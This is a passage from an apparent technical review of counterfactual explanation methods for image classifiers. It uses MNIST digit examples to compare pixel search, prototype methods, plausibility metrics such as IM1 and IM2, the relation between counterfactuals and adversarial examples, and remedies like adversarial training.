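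The loan results also raise doubts about the MAD search itself. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school data, the MAD penalty left most features unchanged, but here it had almost no effect on any of the five. The simplest explanation is that the penalty weight was too small. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't state the weight for either dataset.

### What per-pixel density misses

Like the MAD penalty, the density score treats each pixel separately, so scattered specks can score well if their individual values are common in the target class. The authors acknowledge that the score doesn't estimate the probability of the whole picture. Because it averages the contributions of 784 pixels, one impossible value can remove no more than that pixel's own contribution.

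Suppose a pixel is black in 70% of the 9s and various shades of grey or white in the rest. Black then has the highest density at that pixel, even for a 9 whose stroke passes through it. Most pixels in MNIST are black in most images, so an entirely black picture could score higher than many real 9s.

An unaltered 4 would probably score well too, because 4s and 9s are black in most of the same places. A search can therefore score well by leaving most of the picture unchanged, even if it doesn't produce a 9. The results table has no rows for unaltered 4s or real 9s, which would have shown how much of each score comes from the shared background.

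This weakens the case for the MAD penalty. On the density score, the penalty closes 96% of the gap between plain descent and Latent-CF, and it beats the prototype method. But the score doesn't measure whether the edits form a plausible stroke, and the paper still describes the pixel searches as making small, out-of-distribution changes at the edges.

### Gaps in the comparison

The paper doesn't state how much a pixel must differ to count as changed. The prototype method sets small changes to exactly zero, whereas ordinary gradient descent tends to leave tiny ones, so some of the difference between 15.5% and 46.5% may come from the optimiser.

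The paper reports how far each feature moved for the loans, but for the digits it reports no distance between the original image and the counterfactual. Latent-CF's higher density could have required a much larger change to the image, and without that distance the table can't show the trade-off between proximity and plausibility.

The authors also leave unclear what the pixel searches minimised. They say that the MAD version uses the weighted L1 distance "instead of the ℓ2 loss". The L2 loss seems to be the gap between the classifier's output and 0.5. If so, replacing it would leave nothing to push the picture towards the new class, so the MAD search must have kept some prediction loss. If the L2 loss is instead a distance between pictures, the "plain" search already had a distance penalty.

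The search probably didn't freeze pixels with a MAD of zero, although their treatment is unstated. At most 38.2% of positions in MNIST as a whole can have a MAD above zero, which is less than the 46.5%.

The experiment also doesn't include a plain L1 search, so it can't separate the effect of the MAD weights from that of the L1 distance.

### The prototype method

Van Looveren and Klaise wanted counterfactuals that resemble the training pictures of the new class. Their objective has five terms:

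L = c · L_pred + β · L1 + L2 + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class, with a lower limit that stops it from falling further once another class is far enough ahead. The L1 and squared L2 terms form the elastic net. L_AE is proportional to the squared difference between x' and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and other pictures badly, so this term penalises pictures that don't look like any digit.

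The last term, L_proto, pulls the picture towards a particular class. The method first encodes a sample of training pictures. For each class other than the original, it then averages the codes of the K pictures nearest to x to get the class prototype. L_proto is proportional to the squared distance between the code of x' and the nearest prototype. Without an encoder, the method uses a nearby training example of the new class as the prototype and measures the distance in the original features.

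The prototype already gives the search a direction, so the search can do without L_pred. This saves a lot of time when the search would otherwise have to estimate the classifier's gradients numerically, which here takes two predictions per pixel at every step.

### IM1 and IM2

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two measures of how well a counterfactual fits the new class. Both use separate autoencoders, one trained only on the target class (AE_t), one only on the original class (AE_o) and one on all classes (AE):

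IM1 = ‖x' − AE_t(x')‖² / (‖x' − AE_o(x')‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_t(x') − AE(x')‖² / (‖x'‖₁ + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and ‖x'‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. An IM1 below 1 means the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the picture better than the original-class one. A low IM2 means the target-class autoencoder and the general one produce similar reconstructions, which Van Looveren and Klaise take as a sign that the picture fits the target class.

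They tested six objectives on 50 digits from each class with three random seeds, using the five nearest pictures for each prototype.

| Objective | IM1 | IM2 × 10 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss and elastic net | 1.56 | 1.65 | 13.06 |
| The same, with autoencoder term | 1.36 | 1.60 | 8.40 |
| The same, with prototype term | 1.16 | 1.09 | 3.06 |
| The same, with both terms | 1.21 | 1.26 | 2.31 |
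| Elastic net and prototype term only | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| Elastic net and both terms, no prediction loss | 1.19 | 1.27 | 4.01 |

The prototype term improved both measures more than the autoencoder term. But every average IM1 was above 1, so even the best version produced pictures that tended to fit the original class better than the new one.

Van Looveren and Klaise also tested how well each objective's pictures matched the distribution of real digits. Pictures from the two objectives without a prototype term mostly failed when each target class was tested separately. Those from the simplest objective rarely failed when all the classes were pooled, because most still resembled their originals, which are also real digits. A plausibility measure therefore has to compare a counterfactual with the target class specifically.

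Later papers disagree about which of the two measures to trust. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) keeps IM1 but drops IM2, because IM2 didn't differ significantly between real and junk data. In *DA-DGCEX*, Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran the prototype method on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and got averages close to the original ones, 1.20 for both IM1 and IM2 × 10. But in two examples, unrealistic digits from the prototype method had a much lower IM1 than more realistic digits from their own method, while IM2 ranked them correctly. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, and their method also did better on IM2 overall.

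Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found problems with both IM1 and IM2. Tiny, adversarial-like changes can get a good IM1, and some classes are easier to reconstruct than others. For example, they show a 1 turned into a 7 and a 1 turned into a 0. The two results look about equally realistic, but the 7's IM1 is half the 0's. An almost black picture had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8.

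IM2 also depends on the pixel scale. For the same pictures from a pixel search, Hvilshøj and colleagues measured an IM2 × 100 of 0.55 with pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, and 2.46 with pixels from 0 to 1. Part of the difference comes from the denominator, ‖x'‖₁, which for a picture with 634 black and 150 white pixels is 392 on the first scale and 150 on the second. They also retrained the autoencoders for each scale, which may account for some of the rest.

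*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) still uses IM1. It reports an average IM1 on MNIST of 0.98 for its own method and 1.23 and 1.64 for two others, all with the same kind of Bayesian network. Its search includes a term that favours pictures a variational autoencoder can reconstruct, so IM1, which is also based on reconstruction, may favour this method.

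### Later tests of pixel search

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* notes that researchers often use Wachter and colleagues' method as a baseline. The later image comparisons described here don't test clipping and MAD weights separately, but they show how a basic pixel search performs on other measures and other pairs of digits.

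Hvilshøj and colleagues used an L1 penalty without MAD weights because all pixels share the same range. They compared this search with the prototype method and with a generative method that edits codes in an invertible network. Their "oracle" score is the share of counterfactuals for which a second, separately trained classifier gives the same class as the first. Where the next table has two values, the first is for pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 and the second is for pixels from 0 to 1. They used new evaluation networks for each scale.

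| Method | L1 plus L2 distance | IM1 | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with L1 | 16.07 | 0.99, 1.06 | 73%, 48% |
| Prototype method | 42.76 | 0.99, 1.04 | 38%, 39% |
| Generative method | 99.17 | 0.88, 0.89 | 93%, 92% |

The pixel search stayed closest to the originals, but the second classifier often did not assign its edited images to the intended class. The prototype method made larger changes and did even worse on this test, and its images generally looked no better than those from the pixel search. Van Looveren and Klaise reported much better results for the prototype method. The generative method was used to explain a different classifier, so its lead may partly be due to that classifier rather than the search.

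Hvilshøj and colleagues also used FakeMNIST, a dataset of digit images whose labels depend only on ten pixels in the top left corner. A good counterfactual should change only those pixels. The pixel search and the prototype method also altered the digit enough to change the output of a separate digit classifier, while the generative method left the digit unchanged.

The Latent-CF experiment may have been unusually easy because it used 4s and 9s, which have similar shapes. When Van Looveren and Klaise let the simplest search end in any other class, only 46 of 5,375 counterfactuals were 1s. Zagorac (2024), in *A Study on Counterfactual Explanations*, tested every pair of digits, with 100 pictures per pair and five repetitions. Wachter and colleagues' method almost always reached the target class, but its pictures looked implausible whether the two digits were similar or dissimilar.

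About 40% of the pixels stayed the same, which matches the 60.0% changed in the Latent-CF experiment with clipping. Zagorac suggests that the unchanged pixels are the three outermost rings, which are usually black. These rings contain 300 pixels (the thesis gives 310), or 38% of the picture. But a pixel search can brighten black pixels, as the linear example shows. If the software kept pixels between 0 and 1, clipping alone could leave a similar share unchanged, scattered across the background. Clipping may not fully explain the result, though, because a search in an autoencoder's code left about the same share unchanged.

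Zagorac measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to a sample of real digits of the target class. For every method, implausibility rose with the distance between the two classes. This is likely under this measure for any search that stays near the original image x, because a counterfactual close to x is about as far from the target class as x was.

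## Proximity, plausibility and faithfulness

Proximity, plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties, and a counterfactual image can have one without the others. How much it matters that the image is still far from the target class therefore depends on its purpose.

Proximity is the distance between x and x' under a stated measure, and a different measure can reverse which of two pictures is closer.

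Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, express plausibility as the condition p(x', y') ≥ δ, where p is the density of real examples of the target class y' around x' and δ is a cut-off that the user chooses. They call a counterfactual δ-plausible if it is the closest image to x that meets this condition and that the classifier assigns to the target class.

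Faithfulness is how accurately x' shows what the classifier responds to. It is harder to formalize because it can't be measured from the two images alone. One simple check is to undo part of the edit and run the classifier again. If the output barely changes, that part of the edit shows something the classifier ignores.

### Three pictures classified as a 9

The noisy 4 from the clipped search in the linear example is close to the original, at an L2 distance of 1.68. All 417 of its changes raise the score, so the edit is faithful to the classifier's weights. But a person still sees a 4, so the picture is not plausible.

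A real 9 from the training set is fully plausible, but it is far from the 4, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found with their decision tree. It differs from the 4 in slant, thickness and position as well as in its closed top, so a viewer can't tell which of these differences affected the output.

Suppose a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, draws a clean 9 by painting a white stroke across the open top of the 4. The stroke covers 50 black pixels. Suppose also that 30 of them have a weight of +0.10 and 20 have a weight of −0.05, so the score rises by 3 − 1 = 2 and just reaches the boundary. The L2 distance is 7.07.

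The picture is plausible and the classifier accepts it, but the stroke gives a misleading impression of why. A viewer would conclude that the classifier responds to a closed top, which is only partly right. Two fifths of the stroke, 20 pixels, lowers the score for a 9. If those pixels had stayed black, the score would have been one point higher and the probability 0.73 instead of 0.5.

### An argument against nearest-pixel search

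Much of the criticism of pixel search comes down to this argument:

1. An explanation of a decision shows the smallest change that alters the output.
2. For an image, the smallest change is noise.
3. Noise tells a viewer nothing about the classes.
4. So a search for the smallest change doesn't explain the classifier.

The argument doesn't quite follow as it stands. If an explanation is defined as the smallest change, and the smallest change is noise, then the noise is the explanation, even if viewers learn little or nothing from it. The conclusion also depends on assuming that an explanation must teach the viewer something about the classes. With that assumption added, the argument works better as an objection to defining explanations by the size of the change.

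Requiring the smallest change is still useful because it rules out changes that have no effect on the model's decision. Undoing such a change always brings the image closer to the original. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two altered loan applications that a lender's model would accept. One is as close as possible to the applicant's own. The other is identical except that it also changes her gender from female to male, which has no effect on the model. If she sees only the second, she will think that her gender counted against her. A real 9 with thicker strokes misleads in the same way, by suggesting that stroke thickness mattered.

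But which edit is smallest depends on the chosen distance, and removing irrelevant changes doesn't determine which relevant ones remain. In the linear example, the smallest edit is the 417 faint changes under L2 and 20 white pixels under L1. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They also doubt that the smallest change is always the most helpful, and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

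### Whether the smallest change has to be noise

The claim that the smallest label-changing edit to an image is noise has plenty of support for ordinary classifiers. Freiesleben, much like Dombrowski and colleagues, explains that the nearest image with a different label is likely to come from a region where the classifier had no training data and its labels are unreliable.

This claim is about trained classifiers, not images. Suppose a classifier gave the correct label to every picture that has one. It would label a 4 with faint static as a 4, so the search would have to keep changing the picture until a person no longer saw a 4. The search might stop at something halfway between a 4 and a 9, which has no correct label, but it could not stop at a 4 with faint static. No such classifier exists, though some networks come closer to this behaviour than others.

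A better distance might also help, such as one that compares features from a network's later layers instead of pixels. Freiesleben considers this promising but gives two reasons for doubt. Some units in those layers respond to several unrelated things, so a distance between their outputs may have no clear meaning either. And many adversarial images look almost identical to their originals, so they would be close under any distance that agrees with human perception, and the search would still find them. He concludes that the choice of distance is only part of the problem, and that the classifiers haven't learned the robust concepts that people use.

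### What noise can tell a viewer

A counterfactual image is supposed to explain a classifier, which may have learned poorly how a 9 differs from a 4, so noise can be a faithful explanation even if it doesn't show that difference. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes what someone or something believes, which need not match reality. Their example is a person who considers somebody trustworthy for being a Capricorn. "If he weren't a Capricorn, she wouldn't trust him" correctly explains her trust, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, if a network classifies a picture as a 9 because 417 pixels changed slightly, a picture that shows those changes correctly explains the classification.

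Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, also prefer a poor-looking counterfactual that correctly reveals which features a classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't. They are concerned with classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by relying on the background. An explanation has to expose this flaw, and a search that rewards only realistic images may not.

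Bender and colleagues don't accept noise as an explanation, however. A classifier's output fluctuates from one picture to the next in ways that aren't typical of its behaviour over larger changes, and a search for the smallest change exploits those fluctuations. They therefore ask for a change to which the classifier responds strongly. Their term "fidelity" covers both this requirement and the requirement that the change be plausible in practice. Combining the two makes it harder to describe a picture like the noisy 4, which is faithful because it is implausible.

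Noise also reveals much the same thing about every image. If faint static can change the network's label for nearly every digit, it shows that the network is fragile but hardly helps to explain why this particular 4 was called a 4. That is enough for an engineer who wants to find the network's nearest failure, but not for someone who wants to know which visible parts of the digit mattered.

Wachter and colleagues point out that a feature can matter to a model even if a single counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law-school results, the counterfactuals changed race for the Black students but not for the white students, even though the same network made all the predictions. Likewise, if a search leaves the stem of a 4 unchanged, that isn't evidence that the classifier ignores stems, whether the image is noisy or clean.

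So the argument against nearest-pixel search holds if the aim is to show, in a way a person can see, how the classifier distinguishes the classes, but not if the aim is to show how small a change to the image can change the output.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The noisy 4 would usually be called an adversarial example. Whether it is also a counterfactual depends on the definitions, which researchers disagree about. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest class-changing edit, as DeepFool defines it, "a counterfactual by a different name". They argue that the usual adversarial methods use unsuitable distances, which spread the edit over many variables, and that the resulting pictures seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They therefore say that a counterfactual should come from a possible world.

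Freiesleben reports two objections that Browne and Swift made to this account. First, an unsuitable distance makes counterfactuals less relevant, but they are still counterfactuals. Second, adversarial attacks also work in the physical world, so they can't all describe impossible worlds. One example is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Browne and Swift argue instead that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in the meaning of their inputs. A person can make sense of a change in income but not a change in pixel 412, although the mathematics is the same for both.

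The possible-world condition has another weakness for digits. A 4 with faint static is a possible picture of a 4, since a bad scanner might produce one, but it is a poor counterfactual because it isn't a possible picture of a 9.

Freiesleben rejects the idea that the two are the same thing under different names. With a classifier that is always right, a search could still find the nearest picture of another class, but nobody could fool the classifier, so there would be counterfactuals and no adversarial examples. He proposes two criteria to separate them, the relation to the true label and the tolerance on proximity:

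- x' is an alternative to x if f(x') ≠ f(x), where f here stands for the class that the classifier outputs.
- x' is a counterfactual to x if it is an alternative and no other alternative is closer to x.
- x' is adversarial to x if it is an alternative, lies within a chosen distance ε of x, and has a true label that differs from f(x').

An adversarial picture must therefore be misclassified and lie within distance ε of the original. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, whether or not it is classified correctly. The next table applies these definitions to four pictures, assuming that ε is large enough to include small amounts of noise.

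| Original | Altered picture | Counterfactual? | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, classified as 4 | Nearest noisy 4, classified as 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 4, classified as 4 | Noisier 4, classified as 9 | No | Yes |
| 4, classified as 4 | Real 9, classified as 9 | No | No |
| 4, wrongly classified as 9 | Nearest noisy 4, classified as 4 | Yes | No |

The last row shows that a change can be noise without causing a misclassification. If a network mistakes a 4 for a 9 and a little static corrects the mistake, the new picture has the right label, so it can't be adversarial under Freiesleben's definitions. But this static is as meaningless to a viewer as static that causes a mistake. So although the definitions clearly distinguish explanations from attacks, they don't identify the pictures that inform people.

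These definitions are also stricter than ordinary usage. A clean 9 from a generative model counts only as an alternative, as does any picture from a gradient search that missed the nearest solution or continued to a probability of 0.99. Freiesleben treats closeness as the less essential of the two criteria, because an alternative that isn't the nearest may still be a relevant explanation. The true label is harder to use in practice because somebody has to supply it for every altered picture, and a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 doesn't have one.

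### What plausibility costs in distance

A plausibility condition only removes candidates, so the nearest counterfactual image that meets it is at least as far from the original as the nearest counterfactual image overall.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compare how far two kinds of counterfactual are from the original input. The "sparse" counterfactual is the nearest input with the desired output. The "data support" counterfactual is the nearest such input that also has a non-zero probability under the true data distribution. They state that if a perfect generative model produces the data, the data support counterfactual is at most twice as far away as the sparse one.

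One way to derive this limit is with the triangle inequality. Let s be the nearest noisy counterfactual, at a distance c from x, and let r be the realistic image nearest to s. Since x is also realistic, r is at most c from s, and therefore at most 2c from x. If the classifier also assigns r to the target class, then r is a realistic counterfactual at most twice as far from x as s is.

For images, that last condition is doubtful. The realistic picture nearest to a noisy 4 is probably a clean 4, which has the wrong class. In an invented example, pictures have two pixels, and the second is black in every real picture. A generative model that always leaves the second pixel black therefore describes the data perfectly. The classifier's score is the first pixel plus ten times the second, and a picture is in the target class if its score is at least 0.7. Starting from (0.2, 0), a realistic picture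 has to raise the first pixel by 0.5. Without the restriction to realistic pictures, an L2 change of 0.05 is enough, nearly all of it in the second pixel. Requiring plausibility makes the distance about ten times larger here, even with a perfect generative model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues expect the gap to exceed their limit in practice, because real generative models are imperfect. They tested two credit datasets, with 10 and 23 features, and no images. They measured the size of a change by how many percentiles each feature moved, either in total or for the feature that moved most. A search within a variational autoencoder produced larger changes on both measures than two methods that searched for the nearest counterfactual.

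Artelt and Hammer measured how much farther away the closest counterfactual is when its density must be above a cut-off, using handwritten digits. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the training pictures of each class and approximated the density at any point by its largest component alone. The region where one component is above the cut-off is an ellipsoid, so they could find the closest counterfactual within each ellipsoid exactly and keep the closest overall. They did this for softmax regression (a linear classifier for several classes) and a decision tree. They gave each test digit a random target class and minimised L1 distance. The next table gives the medians.

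| Classifier | L1 distance, closest | L1 distance, plausible | Log-density, closest | Log-density, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 36.74 | 110.10 | −164.03 | −112.40 |
| Decision tree | 36.69 | 114.78 | −170.25 | −110.48 |

Requiring plausible counterfactuals roughly tripled their distance from the original images for both classifiers. The dataset isn't MNIST and uses a different brightness scale, so only the ratios are comparable with earlier figures. The improvement in density is more convincing because the densities come from a separate estimator rather than the mixture used to constrain the search.

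The factor of three depends on the cut-off. They set δ to the median density of the target class's training digits, so about half of those real digits would have counted as implausible. A lower cut-off would allow closer pictures. The factor also varied a lot between datasets. With softmax regression, it was a little under two for house prices and nearly ten for a dataset of wines.

The pictures changed in line with the numbers. Most of the closest counterfactuals looked adversarial, in that a person could still recognise the original digit but not the requested one, while most of the plausible ones looked like the requested digit. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, got a similar result with a different method, building each picture from ten basic patterns learned from the data. In both papers they caution that they looked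 at only some samples and that a proper test would need a user study.

### When plausible pictures stop depending on the classifier

Requiring plausibility can also make a picture less informative about the classifier. Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier makes no errors, its δ-plausible counterfactuals don't depend on the classifier at all. A weaker condition is enough for a single picture. Let z be the picture closest to our 4 among those with a density of at least δ for the class 9. If the classifier assigns z to 9, then z is the δ-plausible counterfactual, regardless of how the classifier labels other pictures.

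Suppose the 9s in some training set all carry a small mark in the corner. One classifier recognises 9s by their shape and another by the mark. The picture z is a typical 9 with both the shape and the mark, so both classifiers label it a 9. Both get the same explanation, and a viewer can't tell which one relies on the mark. Without the density condition, the closest counterfactuals would probably differ, since changing only the corner would be enough to change the second classifier's output.

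The digit experiment suggests the same. Softmax regression and the decision tree led to different pictures without the density condition and almost identical ones with it. Artelt and Hammer also cite the similar distances for the two classifiers as support, but this is weak evidence because the distances were even closer without the condition, at 36.74 and 36.69, although those pictures differed.

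Whether independence from the classifier is a fault depends on what the counterfactual is for. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between understanding a model's decision boundary and advising a person on what to change, and their paper is about advice. Because a bank may replace its model before an applicant acts on the advice, they tested whether counterfactuals computed for one model still worked for others of similar accuracy. Counterfactuals from the autoencoder still worked more often than the nearest ones in almost every comparison. One exception was the transfer from a random forest to linear models on the larger feature set, where they did slightly worse.

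Advice that works under many models is better for the applicant, but someone auditing one particular model learns less about that model from it. The plausible picture still provides a check, because if the classifier rejects z, the search must continue, and the final picture then depends on the classifier's error.

Staying near real data doesn't guarantee a faithful counterfactual either. Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's output also fluctuates between realistic pictures, so a search restricted to these can still find a change that happens to flip the output but isn't typical of the classifier. They therefore follow the gradients of a second network, trained to imitate the classifier with a smoother output. Freiesleben points out that stand-in models may match the original closely enough for an attack but not for an explanation. Bender and colleagues limit this risk by continuing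 the search until the original classifier's output changes, but the second network's gradients still set the direction of the edit.

### How people edit misclassified pictures

Researchers often claim that people find their counterfactuals plausible, but few have tested this with users. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual methods included any user evaluation. In two user studies, they had people create counterfactuals for misclassified images from MNIST and the QuickDraw doodle collection. They then compared these with computed counterfactuals for the same errors.

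The computed counterfactuals came from four methods. The first, which Delaney and colleagues call Min-Edit, is the pixel search of Wachter and colleagues with a plain L1 penalty. Two others also search the pixels but use an autoencoder to keep the result near real data, and one of these is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. The fourth, Revise, searches the compressed code of a variational autoencoder.

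Delaney and colleagues distinguish three meanings of plausibility that the literature tends to conflate, and measure each differently. If plausible means close to the original image, they use L1 and L2 distance. If it means typical of the data as a whole, they use measures of how unusual an image is, including IM1 and the local outlier factor. If it means typical of the new class, they measure how closely the image resembles that class's prototypes, which were chosen to match, as a set, the distribution of the training data.

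People made larger, "meaningful" edits rather than minimal ones, bringing the picture closer to the prototypes of the counterfactual class. This counts against the assumption that the closest counterfactual is the one people would find natural, and it favours judging plausibility by the target class.

The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness. People drawing by hand can't see the network's gradients, so their edits express their own idea of a good 4 or 9, and the network may respond to something else entirely. The task also differs from the one in the linear example. If a network takes a badly written 4 for a 9, the obvious way to explain the error is to draw a better 4, which is inherently closer to a prototype. People might edit more sparingly if they had to turn a well-written 4 into a 9. Delaney and colleagues describe the finding as a preference for explanations based on prototypes,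 but the explanations people draw may not be the ones they learn most from. Testing that would require checking whether viewers predict the classifier's behaviour better after seeing an explanation.

### Counting pixels or counting features

A larger edit is not necessarily less sparse if sparsity refers to the features that change rather than the pixels. Bender and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a face that a classifier places on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", so that a faint combination of unrelated pixels is enough to change the output. They would rather change one feature decisively, such as the mouth, and leave everything else intact.

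Counting changed pixels and counting changed features can give very different measures of sparsity. In a hypothetical example, one edit to a 256 by 256 pixel photograph changes a mouth covering 1,500 pixels, or 2.3% of the picture, and another changes 200 scattered pixels, or 0.3%. The scattered edit is more than seven times as sparse by pixel count, but the mouth edit changes only one feature. The scattered pixels may touch the hair, skin and background without changing any of them in a way a person could name.

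For a viewer, the number of changed features is clearly a better guide than the number of changed pixels, since nobody can take in 200 separate specks. But counting features requires a list of them, and it isn't always clear what counts as one feature. A smile changes the mouth, moves the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so it may count as one feature or three. If the features come from a generative model or a fixed set of patterns, the search can show only changes that the model or patterns can express. With Artelt and Hammer's ten patterns, for example, the explanation could not show a classifier's response to one stray pixel in a corner unless some combination of the patterns could produce that pixel. Counting pixels avoids this problem because it includes every pixel.

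In practice, Bender and colleagues' method still relies partly on pixels. To keep edits sparse, it uses an L1 penalty on the difference between the original image and the counterfactual, and resets some regions to their original pixels. These steps confine the edit to a few places, which often coincide with facial features but don't have to.

Another of their examples shows why one sparse edit may not be enough. A classifier switches from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair is darkened, and also when a beard is added. Each edit changes a single feature. The effect of darker hair is expected, but the effect of the beard exposes a flaw, because the classifier has apparently learned that people with beards are seldom blond. A search that returned only the smaller edit could miss this flaw, however it counted the changes. Their method therefore looks for several counterfactuals and prevents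 each new one from repeating earlier changes.

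## Changing the classifier or the search space

A distance penalty changes how a pixel search spreads its edits, but the search still follows the classifier's gradients and can change each pixel separately. Some researchers have therefore retrained the classifier to make its gradients less noisy. Others have kept the classifier and either compared network activations instead of pixels or searched only among images that a generative model can produce.

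### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training changes a training picture slightly, for instance by at most ε per pixel, to raise the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly.

For a linear classifier, the worst such change moves the score in the wrong direction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the linear example that sum is 41.7, so with ε = 0.1 the score can move by 4.17, more than twice the 2 points between the picture and the boundary. Training can reduce this movement only by shrinking weights, so a weight stays well away from zero only if it helps enough to separate real 4s from real 9s. A corner pixel that is black in every real picture doesn't help separate them, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero, while ordinary training would leave it at its random starting value.

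Suppose that adversarial training removed the 734 weak weights and left the 50 strong ones unchanged. Even without a distance penalty, plain pixel descent would then brighten only those 50 pixels, by 0.4 each. The L2 distance would rise from 1.31 to 2.83, because the closer counterfactuals would no longer exist.

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but Altmeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation. A flexible network can learn to respond to implausible changes, and adversarial training makes it unlearn some of these responses. They cite a 2020 study by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, which found more meaningful counterfactuals for more robust networks. But adversarial training doesn't always help enough. Theobald and colleagues used an adversarially trained MNIST network, and many of their pixel searches still gave unconvincing pictures.

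*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* combines a robust classifier with a search designed for sparse edits. The paper reports that earlier pixel methods made spurious changes to the background. Its optimiser, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, keeps x' within a fixed distance of x instead of adding a distance penalty. At each step, it finds the allowed image that would be best if the gradient stayed constant, then moves part of the way towards it.

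As with penalties, an L1 limit concentrates the change, an L2 limit spreads it, and distances between the two give intermediate patterns. If the distance raises each change to the power 1.5, and we ignore the limits of black and white, a pixel with twice the slope changes four times as much, so pixels with steep slopes stand out more than under L2.

The resulting edits were subtle and specific to the target class. They also revealed classifiers that relied on irrelevant features of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. So a pixel search can produce informative pictures without a generative model if the classifier is robust.

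### Training on counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues go further and generate counterfactuals during training. Their method, counterfactual training, runs a gradient search from some of the training pictures and uses the results in two ways.

A search produces a finished counterfactual when it reaches the required probability. The method then trains the network to give a higher score to a real picture of the target class and a lower score to the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, these two effects increasingly cancel out. The method also keeps pictures from early in each search, before any pixel has changed by more than ε. It treats these as adversarial examples and trains the network to classify them correctly, so it needs no separate search for them.

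The gains on MNIST were small. The average L1 distance from a counterfactual to real pictures of the target class fell by 6.4%. A second measure, which compares the two sets of pictures as distributions, got 70% worse, but its standard error was 218 percentage points, so the result is almost uninformative. In one MNIST example, the retrained network gave recognisable digits where the ordinary one did not. The headline reduction in implausibility, of up to 90%, was on an artificial dataset of concentric circles.

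These figures don't show how much the training would improve a basic pixel search, because the test used a search called ECCCo. ECCCo has an L1 penalty and a further term that favours pictures the network scores highly for the target class.

The counterfactuals were also further from the originals, by 35% in a test that froze the top five and bottom five rows of pixels. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the increase to the ordinary network's vulnerability to adversarial changes, which let the search reach the target class with much smaller changes to the image. The search reached the target class every time with both networks.

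### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same task. The networks should roughly agree on the slopes that the training data determine, but each has its own random values for slopes that the data do not determine, such as those for a linear classifier's corner pixels. Averaging 25 independent random values reduces their typical size to a fifth, so a search on the average prediction is less likely to follow these random slopes.

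In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut and colleagues (2021) use an ensemble for a search that changes only a few pixels at a time. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, this paper shows that generating plausible counterfactuals is almost trivial when the ensemble has also had adversarial training. Because the result combines averaging with adversarial training, it doesn't show how well averaging works alone.

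### A different classifier gives a different explanation

If a hospital already uses a network to read scans, counterfactuals computed from a retrained copy explain the copy, not the network in use. The two may agree on nearly every scan and still depend on different features. Adversarial training is especially likely to cause such a difference, since it aims to remove the network's response to fine patterns. If the original network relied on one of those patterns, the copy's counterfactuals could fail to show it.

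If a network is not yet in use, the developer can deploy the robust version and explain that one. Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactual training still helped when they used it only for the second half of training, so it might work as a final adjustment to an existing network. The explanations would apply to the network in use only if the adjusted version replaced the original.

### Measuring distance between activations

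A distance penalty can compare what happens inside a network when it processes x and x'. Let h_k(x) be the list of activations, the numbers that layer k outputs for picture x. A feature distance adds up the squared differences over several layers:

d(x, x') = Σ_k w_k · ‖h_k(x') − h_k(x)‖²

Here w_k is the weight of layer k. Elliott and colleagues use a distance of this kind in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. Faint static adds little to a pixel distance. If it changes the classifier's output, though, its effect must grow as it passes through the layers, and a feature distance includes that growth.

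The distance needs to use layers whose features respond strongly to static and only moderately to a clean stroke. In the linear example, the score is the only feature, and both the static and the stroke have to raise it by 2, so a distance based on the score alone is the same for both.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that the features must also come from a robust network. An ordinary network's features are easy to fool, so a search can find a picture that is close to the original by this distance but changes the output for no visible reason. They take the features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and use it only to measure distance, so the classifier being explained does not have to be retrained.

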